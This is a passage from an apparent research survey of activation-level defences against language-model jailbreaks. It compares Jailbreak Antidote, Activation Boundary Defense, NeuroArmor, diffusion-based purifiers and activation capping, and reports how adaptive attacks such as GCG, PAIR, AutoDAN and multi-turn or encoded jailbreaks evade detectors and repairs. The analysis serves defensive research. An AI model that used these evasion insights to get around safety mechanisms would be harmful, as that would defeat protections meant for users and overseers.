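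The tests covered nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, 100 harmful requests and ten kinds of jailbreak. The share of jailbreaks blocked (100% minus the attack success rate) rose from 61.4% to 100% on Llama-3-70B and from 68.9% to 99.4% on Llama-3-8B. On Llama-3.1-8B it rose only from 63.1% to 78.0%, while a defence that combines answers to several rewordings of the prompt blocked 86.6%. The blocking rates for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-1.5-7B are identical for every defence tested, so one set is probably a copying error. The scoring was generous to the defences, because an attack counted as successful only if a judge model rated the answer 10 out of 10 for harmfulness.

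Performance in ordinary use changed little. When a judge model compared answers to harmless instructions, the defended models won 47.4% to 53.5% of comparisons with their undefended versions, where 50% means no difference. Response time changed by at most 4%.

These results depend on choosing a suitable α for each model. Shen and colleagues tried 20 values per model, but they do not explain how they chose the one behind each headline score. In one of their examples, the model with no shift refused to write a racist letter about a colleague's marriage, but answered when the prompt asked how people had written such letters in the past. At α = 0.28, it refused both requests and still wrote a friendly letter of congratulation. At α = 0.51, it refused to write the friendly letter too.

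Because the defence shifts the hidden state in the same way for every prompt, it works like lowering the threshold for refusal. It does not identify or undo whatever the jailbreak changed. An attacker can try to compensate by finding a prompt whose hidden state starts further from refusal.

The main tests used fixed jailbreak prompts from earlier studies that had not been adapted to the defence. Shen and colleagues also reran three automated attacks against the defended model. GCG uses gradients to build a suffix of odd-looking tokens, PAIR has another language model rewrite the prompt repeatedly, and AutoDAN evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm. On Llama-3-8B, these attacks succeeded on 5% to 9% of requests, compared with an average of 0.6% for the fixed prompts. On Llama-2-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 54% to 17%. The defence therefore helps against standard attacks that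 can respond to it, but the paper describes no attack designed to defeat the shift.

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, object to shifting every prompt alike, as Jailbreak Antidote does. Their own shift depends on the state:

h′ = h + λΔh

Here λ sets the strength and Δ is a learned matrix. Δh should be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to a fixed refusal direction r for malicious ones. To keep Δh small for harmless prompts, Sheng and colleagues find directions in which harmless states have almost no component and make Δ act only on those. They then fit Δ to the malicious prompts by least squares.

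Suppose that a hidden state has two components and every harmless state has the form (a, 0). Δ can then be r multiplied by the second component. This shifts the state (3, 1) by r and leaves (3, 0) unchanged. But, like closed-loop control, it would also fail to correct a jailbreak that produced a state of the harmless form, such as (5, 0).

### Keeping states within a boundary

A single direction may not describe well where refusal happens. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, recorded the hidden states of Vicuna-7B for 20,000 harmless prompts, 8,556 harmful prompts and 3,951 jailbreaks made with seven methods. In most layers, no flat boundary separated harmless from harmful states. The harmful states formed a cluster, and most jailbreaks fell outside it, especially in the lower and middle layers. Gao and colleagues call the edge of this cluster the "safety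 boundary". The model usually recognises and refuses harmful requests whose states fall inside it.

Gao and colleagues also show that small samples can easily mislead. With 60 prompts of each kind, the jailbreak states at layer 14 lay between the harmless and harmful ones, as Shen and colleagues had found, but with 500 of each, they lay on the harmful side. Both plots used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Gao and colleagues themselves criticise t-SNE for distorting the overall layout, so neither plot is strong evidence about where jailbreak states lie.

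To test whether leaving the cluster weakens refusal, they pushed the states of harmful prompts a distance r in random directions. Without a push, the model refused more than 99% of these prompts. When they pushed the states at the first layer, refusals fell sharply once r was between 10 and 20. However, they counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". A model too damaged to write properly would also stop producing such phrases, so the fall may partly reflect that damage.

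Their method, Activation Boundary Defense, limits individual components of the hidden state. It replaces a component x with

x′ = μ + α · tanh(β(x − μ))

Here μ is the average component value at that layer over 400 harmful prompts. The function tanh is S-shaped and stays between −1 and 1, so x′ is always within α of μ. With μ = 0 and α = β = 1, a component of 0.2 hardly changes, while a component of 3 becomes 0.995.

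Small deviations from μ are multiplied by αβ. Gao and colleagues describe the change to values near μ as negligible, which is true only if αβ is close to 1. Their search for good settings started from α = 1 and β = 0.5, which would halve even small deviations, and the paper does not give the final values.

The search chooses α, β, the layers and the share of components to limit. It favours settings that block more attacks and change fewer layers. It selected layers 5 and 12 in Vicuna-7B and layers 2 and 12 in Llama-2-7B. Gao and colleagues see this as evidence that lower and middle layers are important, but the search began with layers 2 and 12 switched on.

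As evidence that the defence works as intended, the researchers drew a ball around 80% of the harmful states. Fewer than 40% of jailbreak states lay inside this ball before the defence, and all of them did afterwards. But squeezing any set of states toward a central point could have the same effect, and the paper does not report how many harmless states ended up in the ball.

The headline claim is that the defence blocks more than 98% of attacks on average, with less than 2% loss of general ability. The results for Vicuna-7B on 520 harmful requests are less uniform:

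| Attack on Vicuna-7B | Blocked without the defence | Blocked with it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request with no jailbreak | 96.73% | 99.81% |
| GCG, one suffix for all requests | 87.50% | 99.68% |
| GCG, a suffix for each request | 5.29% | 98.23% |
| PAIR | 28.18% | 91.51% |
| AdvPrompter, a model trained to write suffixes | 82.05% | 97.65% |
| COLD-Attack, which optimises fluent suffixes | 59.86% | 98.02% |
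| AutoDAN | 2.50% | 20.77% |
| Average | 51.73% | 86.52% |

AutoDAN still succeeded almost four times out of five. The settings search used GCG with a shared suffix, so the defence's good results against GCG are for a kind of attack it was tuned to block.

The 98% figure fits Llama-2-7B better. In a smaller test with 50 requests, the defence blocked an average of 98.4% across unaltered requests and four kinds of jailbreak, but the model already blocked 78.8% without it. The same average for Vicuna-7B with the defence was 75.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to Vicuna's weaker safety training, which leaves it without a clear boundary. Such a defence can only return a state to a refusal region that training has already created.

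The claim about general ability has better support. On 1,000 ordinary instructions, Vicuna-7B's answers scored 3.33 out of 5 with the defence and 3.28 without it. Answers took about a hundredth of a second longer with the defence. These instructions were not chosen to test whether the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, which is the most likely side effect of moving states toward refusal.

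Gao and colleagues do not report any attack optimised against the defended model. A fair test would need such an attack and would also have to account for the flat ends of tanh, which shrink gradients. In the numerical example, tanh passes back only about 1% of the gradient for a component of 3. GCG could therefore fail because its gradients had nearly vanished, as happened with attacks on several image purifiers.

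### Using reworded prompts as targets

Hidden states also differ for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a prompt's subject. *NeuroArmor* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) therefore gives each prompt its own target. It writes three "safe variants" of the prompt that keep the topic but drop any request for harmful help. For a prompt about malware, the variants could ask for an analysis of the risks, an explanation of why a model should refuse, and a lawful alternative.

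The system then works as follows:

1. It runs the model on the prompt and the variants, and records the last token's hidden state in each case.
2. A detector measures how far the prompt's state differs from those of the variants. Part of this comparison uses a safety direction v, the average difference between the states of safe and harmful versions of the same request.
3. If the difference is small, the model answers normally.
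4. If it is large, the system edits the state to produce either a refusal or, for a harmless prompt that only looks suspicious, a helpful answer.

One of the edits pushes the state along v and then blends it with the average state of the variants, μ_s:

h̃ = h + α‖h‖v

h′ = (1 − β)h̃ + βμ_s

The published rules set β to 0.36 or 0.42 for a single-turn prompt, so the blend keeps roughly 60% of the pushed state. Another edit applies when the state points away from v. At its usual strength, it changes a component along v from −1 to 0.25.

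The quality of the target depends on the variants, and most of them come from a crude procedure. Only 18% of the test prompts matched an entry in the system's stored collection. For the rest, the system shortened the prompt to 220 characters and looked for words such as "hack" or "bomb". If it found one, it used variants about risk; otherwise, it used variants asking for ordinary help. An attacker could avoid the listed words or put a long story before the request, and the target would then come from variants asking for ordinary help.

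Lin and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on 2,416 jailbreaks from nine families, including GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and requests encoded in Base64 or translated into Zulu. The attack success rate, which counts any unblocked answer as a success, even a useless one, fell from 41.56% to 1.57%. When GPT-4 judged whether the answers were harmful, the rate fell from 25.66% to 0.87%, so the improvement does not depend on the scoring rule. On Gemma-2-9B, the share of unblocked answers fell from 53.52% to 1.90%.

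Conversations that build up to a harmful request over several turns were harder to stop. On 600 of these, the attack success rate was 13.83% for Llama-3-8B and 26.17% for Gemma-2-9B, down from more than 80% for both.

The system blocked 22.05% of 2,925 harmless but mostly sensitive-sounding prompts, fewer than the 30.26% that the undefended Llama-3-8B blocked, but it still blocked 47.76% of the hardest set. Scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming did not change, because the detector never triggered on those tests. The whole process took 20% longer than ordinary generation.

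The edit alone cannot distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. When Lin and colleagues applied it to every prompt, it blocked every attack but also every harmless prompt. The system relies on the detector and the rules that choose an edit to tell the two apart, so an attacker who gets past those can avoid the repair. Removing any one of three editing operations raised the share of harmless prompts blocked from 22% to about 35%. It is odd that removing different operations had nearly the same effect, which may mean that these runs also lacked some other part of the system.

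The edit stops attacks best in the final block of the network, where the attack success rate was 1.57%. Eight layers from the end, the rate was 17.20%, although the system then blocked only 5.10% of harmless prompts. A late push toward refusal can work because it does not have to recover the original content, as a late repair of image features does.

All these tests used fixed prompts. Lin and colleagues also tried four attacks that took the detector into account, and the success rates were roughly five to ten times as high:

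| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the jailbreak to avoid detection | 8.40% | 12.20% |
| Searching for a suffix that changes the detector's measurements | 15.60% | 21.80% |
| Spreading the request over several turns while keeping the states consistent | 13.50% | 18.90% |
| Reusing an attack built on another model | 10.10% | 14.30% |

The paper does not give the number of prompts or the amount of searching behind these rates. On Gemma-2-9B, the best informed attack did worse than the fixed multi-turn conversations, which succeeded 26.17% of the time. The two tests may have used different requests, but an informed attacker could have reused the fixed conversations. A determined attacker could therefore probably achieve much higher rates than those in the table.

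### Suppressing layers instead of choosing a target

It is also possible to interfere with a jailbreak without deciding where its hidden state should go. A defender can scale the update R that a layer adds to the residual stream:

h_out = h_in + ωR

The ordinary model has ω = 1. Setting ω = 0 skips the layer, so the state passes through unchanged.

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, from February 2026, describes a defence that skips the layers showing the strongest signs of a jailbreak. For each layer, the researchers compressed the hidden states of known harmless and jailbreak prompts to 20 numbers and trained a simple classifier on them. Each classifier estimates the probability that a new prompt is a jailbreak, and the defence skips every layer whose estimate exceeds 0.7. The researchers note that a layer can show signs of a jailbreak without causing it. Skipping such a layer may therefore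 not help.

The experiments used one model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its safety training removed, to separate the effect of the defence from the model's own refusals. Skipping whole layers blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and preserved normal answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts. Skipping only the attention steps blocked 61 and preserved 92.

The study counts broken output as a successful defence, and the model has no refusal training, so many of the blocked attacks may have ended in damaged text instead of a refusal. The study also gives no results for the same jailbreaks without the defence, so some of the 78 may have failed anyway.

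The jailbreaks were fixed prompts collected from the internet, mostly role-play and instructions to ignore safety rules. The classifiers had trained on jailbreaks from the same original collection, and the test included no optimised attacks such as GCG or PAIR. Most of the 22 failures involved a persona that the prompt repeatedly reinforced. The researchers point out that an attack can evade the defence if it spreads its influence over so many layers that no single estimate reaches 0.7. An attacker who knew how the defence worked could do this deliberately.

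*TERM*, from November 2026, adjusts ω gradually. It compares how widely the model spreads its attention while writing with how widely it did so while reading the prompt. If attention stays unusually diffuse, ω falls from 1 to as low as −1, which reverses the layer's update. The comparison with the prompt matters because some harmless prompts produce diffuse attention and some jailbreaks produce concentrated attention.

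Its designers avoid a fixed target because jailbreaks do not seem to share one location. In plots for Llama-3.1-8B, seven families of jailbreak lay in different places, and some overlapped with harmless prompts, including ones that only sound dangerous. The designers acknowledge that a three-dimensional plot cannot rule out a common direction in the full space. The method blocked 97.00% and 98.43% of jailbreaks on two of its three main models. The comparison used the same prompts with and without the defence, so the attacks had not been adapted to it.

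### Fitting a diffusion model to harmless states

Of these defences, *MANATEE* is the most similar to image purification. It trains a diffusion model to learn the score of harmless prompts' hidden states, then uses that score to move unusual states toward more probable ones, much as DiffPure does with images.

This has a practical advantage over the other designs because training needs no harmful prompts. A defender would not have to guess which jailbreaks to collect, whereas the layer-skipping classifiers were trained on one collection and Activation Boundary Defense was tuned on one attack. Like PixelDefend, the method relies on attacks producing improbable states. Attacks may not always do so, since jailbreaks and harmless prompts overlap in *TERM*'s plots.

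The conference abstract reports that, in tests on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the defence reduced attack success rates by up to 100% on certain datasets and preserved performance on harmless prompts. The 100% figure is the best result, so the typical reduction could be much smaller. The abstract does not identify the datasets, give figures for harmless prompts or specify whether the attacks were adapted to the defence. Its one example of an attack is "backdoored prompting", in which a trigger phrase activates behaviour that someone planted during training, a different problem from an ordinary jailbreak.

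A figure of 100% is also hard to assess without knowing whether the attacker had accurate gradients through the denoising steps, because diffusion purifiers for images scored much lower against attacks that used such gradients.

### The designs compared

The percentages in the table are shares of jailbreaks blocked. They are not a ranking, because the models, attacks and scoring rules all differ.

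| Design | Assumed safe region | Attacks fixed in advance | Attacks adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak Antidote | The refusing side of one direction | Ten kinds on nine models: 71.8% to 100% | GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN on three models: 83% to 95% |
| Activation Boundary Defense | A limited range around the average for harmful prompts, which the model refuses | Six kinds on Vicuna-7B: 20.77% to 99.68% | None reported |
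| NeuroArmor | The states of three safe rewordings of the same prompt | Nine families on Llama-3-8B: 98.43%; multi-turn conversations: 86.17% | Four kinds on Llama-3-8B: 84.4% to 91.6% |
| Layer skipping | None; it skips layers that show signs of a jailbreak | 100 prompts from the internet on one model: 78% | None reported |
| *TERM* | None; it weakens or reverses a layer's update | Seven kinds: 97.00% and 98.43% on two models | None in the main comparison |
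| *MANATEE* | The states that harmless prompts produce | Datasets not named; attack success rate cut by up to 100% | Not specified in the abstract |

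## Is a typical activation a safe one?

Designers who move a hidden state toward a "safe" region may use "safe" to mean typical, faithful or acceptable. A state is typical if the model often computes similar states from ordinary text. It is faithful if it still carries the meaning of the prompt. It is acceptable if the rest of the network turns it into an output the designers would allow.

An image purifier can aim to make a picture look natural and preserve its content, and it needs to do little else to get the right label. If the purified picture looks natural and still shows a panda, a good classifier will label it "panda". This reasoning fails for jailbreaks, because the hidden states may already represent the harmful request correctly. In that case, a repair that preserves the meaning may also preserve the harm.

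| Hidden state | Typical | Faithful | Acceptable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a harmful request in plain words, which the model refuses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| From the same request inside a fluent story, which the model answers | Probably | Yes | No |
| Pushed hard toward refusal | Often not | Partly | Yes, if the model can still write a refusal |
| From a rare but harmless request, moved toward a common one | Yes | No | Harmless, but it answers the wrong question |

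Purification should work best on jailbreaks that resemble image attacks, such as GCG suffixes. If a repair removed the suffix's effect and kept everything else, it would leave a plain harmful request, which the model normally refuses. A jailbreak that frames the request as a story has no separate suffix whose effect could be removed. *TrajGuard* reports that malicious intent often stays hidden in the prompt and emerges only as the model writes. Its detector, which tracks how the hidden states drift, caught 95% of attacks. A repair applied only while the model reads the prompt might find nothing unusual to correct.

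### Straight-line steering leaves the natural distribution

Many activation repairs add a vector to the hidden state, which moves it in a straight line. But the states that ordinary text produces often lie along curves, so the repair can move a state to a point that no ordinary text would produce.

Days of the week are a simple case. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the hidden states at layer 28 for each correct answer, and the seven averages formed a loop in calendar order. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line between Tuesday and Friday would be only 0.22 from the centre. The nearest day would be about 0.8 away, almost as far as neighbouring days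 are from each other.

When Wurgaft and colleagues steered along such lines, probability jumped between non-adjacent days. Near the midpoint, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. Steering along the fitted curve instead moved the probability smoothly through the days in between.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found a similar side effect with numbers. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100, until the model's predictions for the next number matched that distribution. They then pushed its hidden states from those for a mean of 300 toward those for a mean of 700. When a straight push brought the predicted mean to 500, the predictions were much more spread out. Pushing them along the curve kept the spread close to 100.

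Both studies use tasks with an obvious order, and Sarfati and colleagues limit their findings to numerical settings. The geometry of refusal may be simpler or more complicated. *Curveball Steering* (2026) varied the curvature directly in synthetic data. Straight-line steering worked well at low curvature but failed badly once the curvature passed about 8 on the study's scale. Stronger pushes made the problem worse, so weakening a harmful push could make it harmless.

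Limiting each component separately can still produce an unusual combination of ordinary values. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with a disc of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives (r, r), which is outside the disc at a distance of r√2 from the centre. Activation Boundary Defense limits components one at a time, so it could have the same problem. Grant, Han and colleagues also found that three common ways of editing hidden states, including adding an average difference, moved them away from the natural distribution in practice.

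An atypical activation can still be harmless. If an edit adds a vector v to the activation h, and the next weight matrix W satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh. That layer computes the same result as before. Distance from the natural distribution is a warning sign, but how much it matters depends on how the difference changes what later layers compute.

### Limiting the push

A designer can keep a steering vector and choose its strength more carefully. In *In-Distribution Steering* (2025), Vogels, Wong and colleagues set the strength separately for each token. They collect prompts on which the model already shows the desired behaviour and compress the hidden states to fewer dimensions. They then measure how far a new state lies from this group with the Mahalanobis distance, which counts distance in units of the group's natural spread in each direction. Let ε be the distance that covers 95%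 of the group. The method chooses

the largest α for which distance(h + αv) ≤ ε

Suppose that the desired states have one dimension, with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and that v = 1. The limit is then 1.96 standard deviations, and a state at 0 gets a push of 2.98. This moves it to the far edge of the group rather than the centre, because the method uses the strongest push that still leaves the state typical. If no push along v reaches the group, the method uses the α that brings the state closest to it.

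Across six models and seven datasets, this setting had the best average rank of the four compared, 1.67. On the refusal dataset it ranked 2.17, behind two others at 1.83. On Llama-3.1-8B its refusal score was −0.19, where higher is better, and the best of the other settings scored 0.50. Staying inside the distribution of refusing states therefore did not reliably produce refusals.

The desired region here also reflects more than typicality. Vogels and colleagues chose prompts that showed the behaviour they wanted, so "in distribution" already means "similar to states that led to acceptable output". Testing the effect of typicality alone requires a model of ordinary states without such labels.

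### A diffusion model of ordinary activations

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) built such a model, the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on a large collection of web pages and recorded the residual stream at layer 15, in the middle of the network, for one billion tokens. They then trained a 3.4-billion-parameter network to remove noise from these vectors, without labels for topic, intent or harm.

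GLP corrects a hidden state much as DiffPure corrects an image:

1. Rescale the state so that each component has mean 0 and variance 1 over the training data. Call the result h.
2. Mix it with Gaussian noise ε, using t = 0.5:

   z = (1 − t) · h + t · ε

3. Return from t = 0.5 to t = 0 in 20 steps of length Δ:

   next z = z − Δ · u(z, t)

4. Undo the rescaling and give the result to the next layer.

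Here u is the network's estimate of ε − h, the direction from the clean state to the noise. The procedure adds noise only once, at the start. Mixing equal parts of state and noise corresponds to α = 0.5 in DiffPure's notation, which is much noisier than the roughly 0.9 DiffPure uses on CIFAR-10. Choosing t involves the same tradeoff as choosing t* for images.

Luo and colleagues tested how much of the original information survives steps 1 to 4 by applying them to almost every hidden state in 2,048 short web texts. The language model's loss in predicting the next token rose by 0.0513, compared with 0.1976 for a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each state from a small number of learned features. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these are increases of about 5% and 22% in perplexity, roughly the effective number of tokens the model chooses among. GLP also worked on the instruction-tuned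 version of the model without retraining, though the loss rose more, by 0.0860.

This is good evidence that GLP is faithful on average, but an average over ordinary web text could still hide serious errors on a few tokens, such as a name, a dose or the word "not".

The evidence that GLP's outputs are typical is less complete. Luo and colleagues compared 50,000 states that GLP generated from pure noise with real ones, using the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets. GLP's states were closer to real ones than the autoencoder's reconstructions were (5.93 versus 6.91), but two sets of real states were only 2.60 apart. Larger versions of GLP trained on a smaller Llama model did better, and the gap between their training loss and its estimated floor halved with each 60-fold increase in compute.

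### More fluent and still "evil"

Luo and colleagues designed GLP to improve steering, and in one test they steered the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B toward "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They used persona vectors, which are directions that push a model toward a character trait. For each trait, the model answered 20 questions ten times, with the vector added at various strengths. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for fluency.

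Strong steering normally damages a model's writing. Applying GLP after each steering edit made the answers more fluent at the same strength of trait, for all three traits, so the model could express more of the "evil" trait before its writing became incoherent.

One example concerns privacy in the digital age. With the vector alone at strength 2.0, the model wrote a barely grammatical answer about supreme knowledge and destroying machines. With GLP and a strength of 3.0, it described itself as an observer "watching and listening to the screams of despair" of people who surrender what they value. Both settings scored 34 out of 100 for fluency, so neither produced good prose, but the version with GLP stayed in character much more consistently.

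The projection evidently made the states more usable and left the trait in place. Luo and colleagues did not measure how typical the steered states were before and after projection, so the claim that GLP returned them to the natural distribution rests on the better fluency. They reasonably report the preserved trait as a success, since they wanted to keep the effect of steering, but it would be a failure for anyone using the same procedure as a defence.

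A short calculation suggests why the trait survived. Suppose that ordinary states follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ along some direction, measured after the rescaling in step 1. With exact denoising from t = 0.5, the share of a push along that direction that remains is

σ / √(σ² + 1)

About 10% survives when σ = 0.1, 71% when σ = 1 and 95% when σ = 3, the same pattern as with images. Language models routinely process web text that is kind, cruel, flattering or careless with facts, so their hidden states probably vary a good deal along directions that represent these traits.

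### Two clusters

The normal distribution has only one peak, but harmful and harmless requests may form separate groups. To see what a purifier would do then, suppose that every harmless state is +1, every harmful state is −1, and the training data contain equal numbers of both.

Noising a harmful state halfway gives −0.5 + 0.5ε, which is positive only when ε is greater than 1, or about 16% of the time. Exact denoising sends positive values to +1 and negative ones to −1, so 84% of harmful states return to the harmful cluster as perfectly typical activations. A sampler that also adds fresh noise at every step, as DiffPure's does, would move about 23% to the other cluster.

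More noise moves more states across, in both directions. With equal clusters, every setting that turns a third of the harmful states harmless also turns a third of the harmless ones harmful. The distance between the clusters matters even more:

| Share of noise, t | States that cross, clusters at ±1 | States that cross, clusters at ±5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0% | practically none |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.00003% |
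| 0.7 | 33% | 1.6% |
| 0.9 | 46% | 29% |

Hidden states have thousands of components, and two groups that differ slightly in many of them can be far apart overall, so the 16% may be much too high for a real model.

The relative size of the clusters matters when they are close together. If only 1% of the training states are harmful and the clusters lie at ±1, halfway noising moves 68% of harmful states to the harmless side and only 0.7% of harmless states the other way. After noising, most of the states near the boundary come from the larger cluster, so the denoiser treats states there as members of it. This defence depends on harmful states being rare, so a harmless topic with the same 1% share would also lose 68% of its states to the common cluster. With the clusters at ±5, rarity makes almost no difference, and only about three harmful states in a million cross.

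Experiments with images show the same kind of threshold. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) describes adding increasing amounts of noise to ImageNet pictures and then denoising them. Only fine details change at low noise levels, but at an intermediate level the class changes suddenly, although some low-level features of the original remain. *Critical windows* (2024) gives rigorous bounds on where such changes occur in mixtures of several groups. The two clusters are the simplest case of such a mixture.

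*Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) adds that a noised image still within its original class's region returns to that class. In its experiments, the average pixel error did not show the point at which the class changed. GLP's small rise in language-model loss is also an average, so it could miss a change of meaning.

A designer can avoid the return to the harmful cluster by training only on harmless states, as MANATEE does. If these states have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, halfway noising and exact denoising bring a harmful state from −1 to 0.80 on average. They also change the state of a harmless but unusual request, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses. If that state starts at −0.8, it ends at 0.82. The gap between the two states shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02, so the later layers can barely distinguish them. The nurse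 then gets a vague answer or an answer to a more ordinary question.

A wider collection of harmless training prompts would help the nurse by making activations from requests like hers typical. It would also move the edge of the harmless region closer to harmful requests that resemble hers. The designer then has to decide which unusual requests to admit, and can't do that by measuring how typical they are.

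### Adding information about behaviour

Designers can give a generative model the missing information directly. UniSteer (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) learns a distribution of hidden states for each description of behaviour, such as "Be helpful". To edit a state, it runs the generative process partway backwards under a description of the current behaviour, then forwards under a description of the desired one.

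Unlike GLP, the method of Shi and colleagues changes the trait. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average score for traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination rose from 5.10 to 81.75 when they asked for those traits. The score for truthful and informative answers rose from 85.91 to 90.80 when they asked for truthfulness. The trait scores leave out answers that a judge found incoherent, so they may overstate the method's effect. Even so, the same generative model can make behaviour better or worse, depending on the description. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the method could amplify harmful behaviour. They did not test it against jailbreaks.

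A defence of this kind would also need a way to decide when to act. UniSteer can classify a state by checking which description gives the best reconstruction of it. On a set of toxic and non-toxic statements, this method was right 80% to 85% of the time across three models, so using it to decide when to make a repair would lead to many wrong decisions.

A simpler approach defines the safe region by the model's usual role. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction v that separates the default assistant persona from other characters a model can play. Its repair, activation capping, sets a minimum τ for the component of the state along v:

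h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If τ = 2, the cap raises a state's component of 0.5 to 2 and leaves a component of 3 unchanged. The researchers set τ near the average value for assistant responses and applied the cap at 8 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 layers of Llama 3.3 70B.

Capping reduced harmful responses to 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. This is the best result here for a repair that returns states to a usual range, although the researchers chose the settings using the same jailbreaks and tests. Many jailbreaks still work. Without capping, they succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, and a 60% cut to an 80% success rate, for example, would leave 32%.

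The study also shows that distance from the assistant is a limited measure of harm. "Angel" and "demon" personas lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Across 275 roles, position along v correlated only moderately with harmful answers, between 0.39 and 0.52. States near the assistant end very rarely led to harm, so being in that region is useful as a sufficient condition for harmlessness, though many harmless states lie outside it.

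Ordinary conversations can leave the region too. In simulated chats of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the assistant persona when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the model's own nature. Some of those chats went badly, and bringing the model back may be right in those cases. But the four tests don't include long personal conversations, so they don't measure how capping affects the ones that were going well.

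### Ordinary at one layer, abnormal at the next

All these methods evaluate a state at the layer where they edit it. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether the later layers also work normally when the state looks normal at that layer. They added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt and became active only when an edit pushed the later layers outside their usual range. Switching the pathways off showed which edits had depended on them.

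Liu and Chen then tried to identify which of the edits that produced the intended answer had worked through a planted pathway. Distance from the nearest natural states was a poor guide. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", it did worse than guessing in every model, because edits that worked through this wrong pathway tended to lie closer to natural states than the others did. GLP has the same weakness, since it too assesses a state only at the layer of the edit. It also treats each token separately, so it cannot detect an unusual combination of tokens that are each ordinary.

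A repair could therefore put a typical activation into layer 15 and get a refusal through processing that never occurs on natural prompts. Such a refusal might not generalise to differently worded requests. The risk seems greatest for repairs trained to produce a particular output. When Liu and Chen optimised edits on models with easily detectable planted pathways, 81% to 100% of the successful edits on the pronoun task relied mostly on those pathways.

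Real models may contain few pathways of this kind. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on later neurons working outside their usual range. But the share was about 30% for one task in Qwen2.5-7B when Liu and Chen prevented the edit from using the directions that normally carry the answer.

One check holds each later neuron within the range it has on natural prompts with the same output, then measures how much of the decision disappears. The check worked well when individual neurons left their usual range, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was abnormal. Designers of activation repairs could run it on the resulting refusals. A large drop would show that a refusal depended on abnormal processing, but a small drop would not rule this out.

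## Testing activation repair against an informed attacker

Most designers of activation repairs have tested them on fixed jailbreak prompts or on general-purpose attacks not adapted to the repair. Many early tests of image purifiers had the same weakness. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) warned that research on language models could repeat the faulty evaluations seen with images.

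*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defence. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. None of the 12 defences edits hidden states while the model runs. The closest is Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to divert harmful hidden states before they lead to an answer. The adapted attack succeeded against it 100% of the time.

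### An attacker who knows the whole system

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends that testers assume the attacker knows how the defence works and give the attack access to the whole defence. For activation repair, the defence includes any detector that triggers the repair, the repair itself and the layers that process the edited activations.

CounterSteer (Russinovich, 2026) protects AI agents against prompt injection by subtracting a fixed direction from the hidden states of all text that a tool returns, such as emails and web pages. This is meant to stop the model from treating that text as instructions. In an unusually thorough test, Russinovich tried attackers with increasing knowledge: one who saw only the outputs, one who rebuilt the defence from its published description, and one who had the exact vector and strength. On gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, the attacker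 who rebuilt the defence compromised none of 12 cases, and the one with the exact vector compromised 2 of 52.

The same study shows that a fixed test can miss attacks that an adaptive attacker would find. Russinovich replayed successful attacks from a public contest in 2,052 test cases. They worked 128 times without the defence and never with it. On a different set of tasks, an automated attacker that kept rewriting its text against the running system succeeded 67.3% of the time without the defence and 17.5% with it. The change of tasks may partly explain why the defence did worse in the second test.

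Testing the parts of a defence separately can be just as misleading. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, re-tested a defence that combines a detector with a repair. Its designers had reported a 0% attack success rate on Llama-3-8B, even for attacks that tried to evade the defence. An attack aimed only at the model's refusals succeeded at most 6.1% of the time because the detector caught nearly all of its prompts, but an attack aimed at both the model and the detector reached a 53.4% success rate. Against the repair, the highest success rate was 30.7%, so the repair seems to help, but much less than originally claimed.

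These percentages leave out requests for which the search produced no candidate attack. In the strongest setting against the detector, the search produced candidates for 88 of 100 requests, and 47 of those succeeded, which gives the reported 53.4%. Two tests of the same defence can differ by several points because they count requests without a candidate differently.

### Checking that the attack works

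Four checks from image research help to show whether a failed attack was competent.

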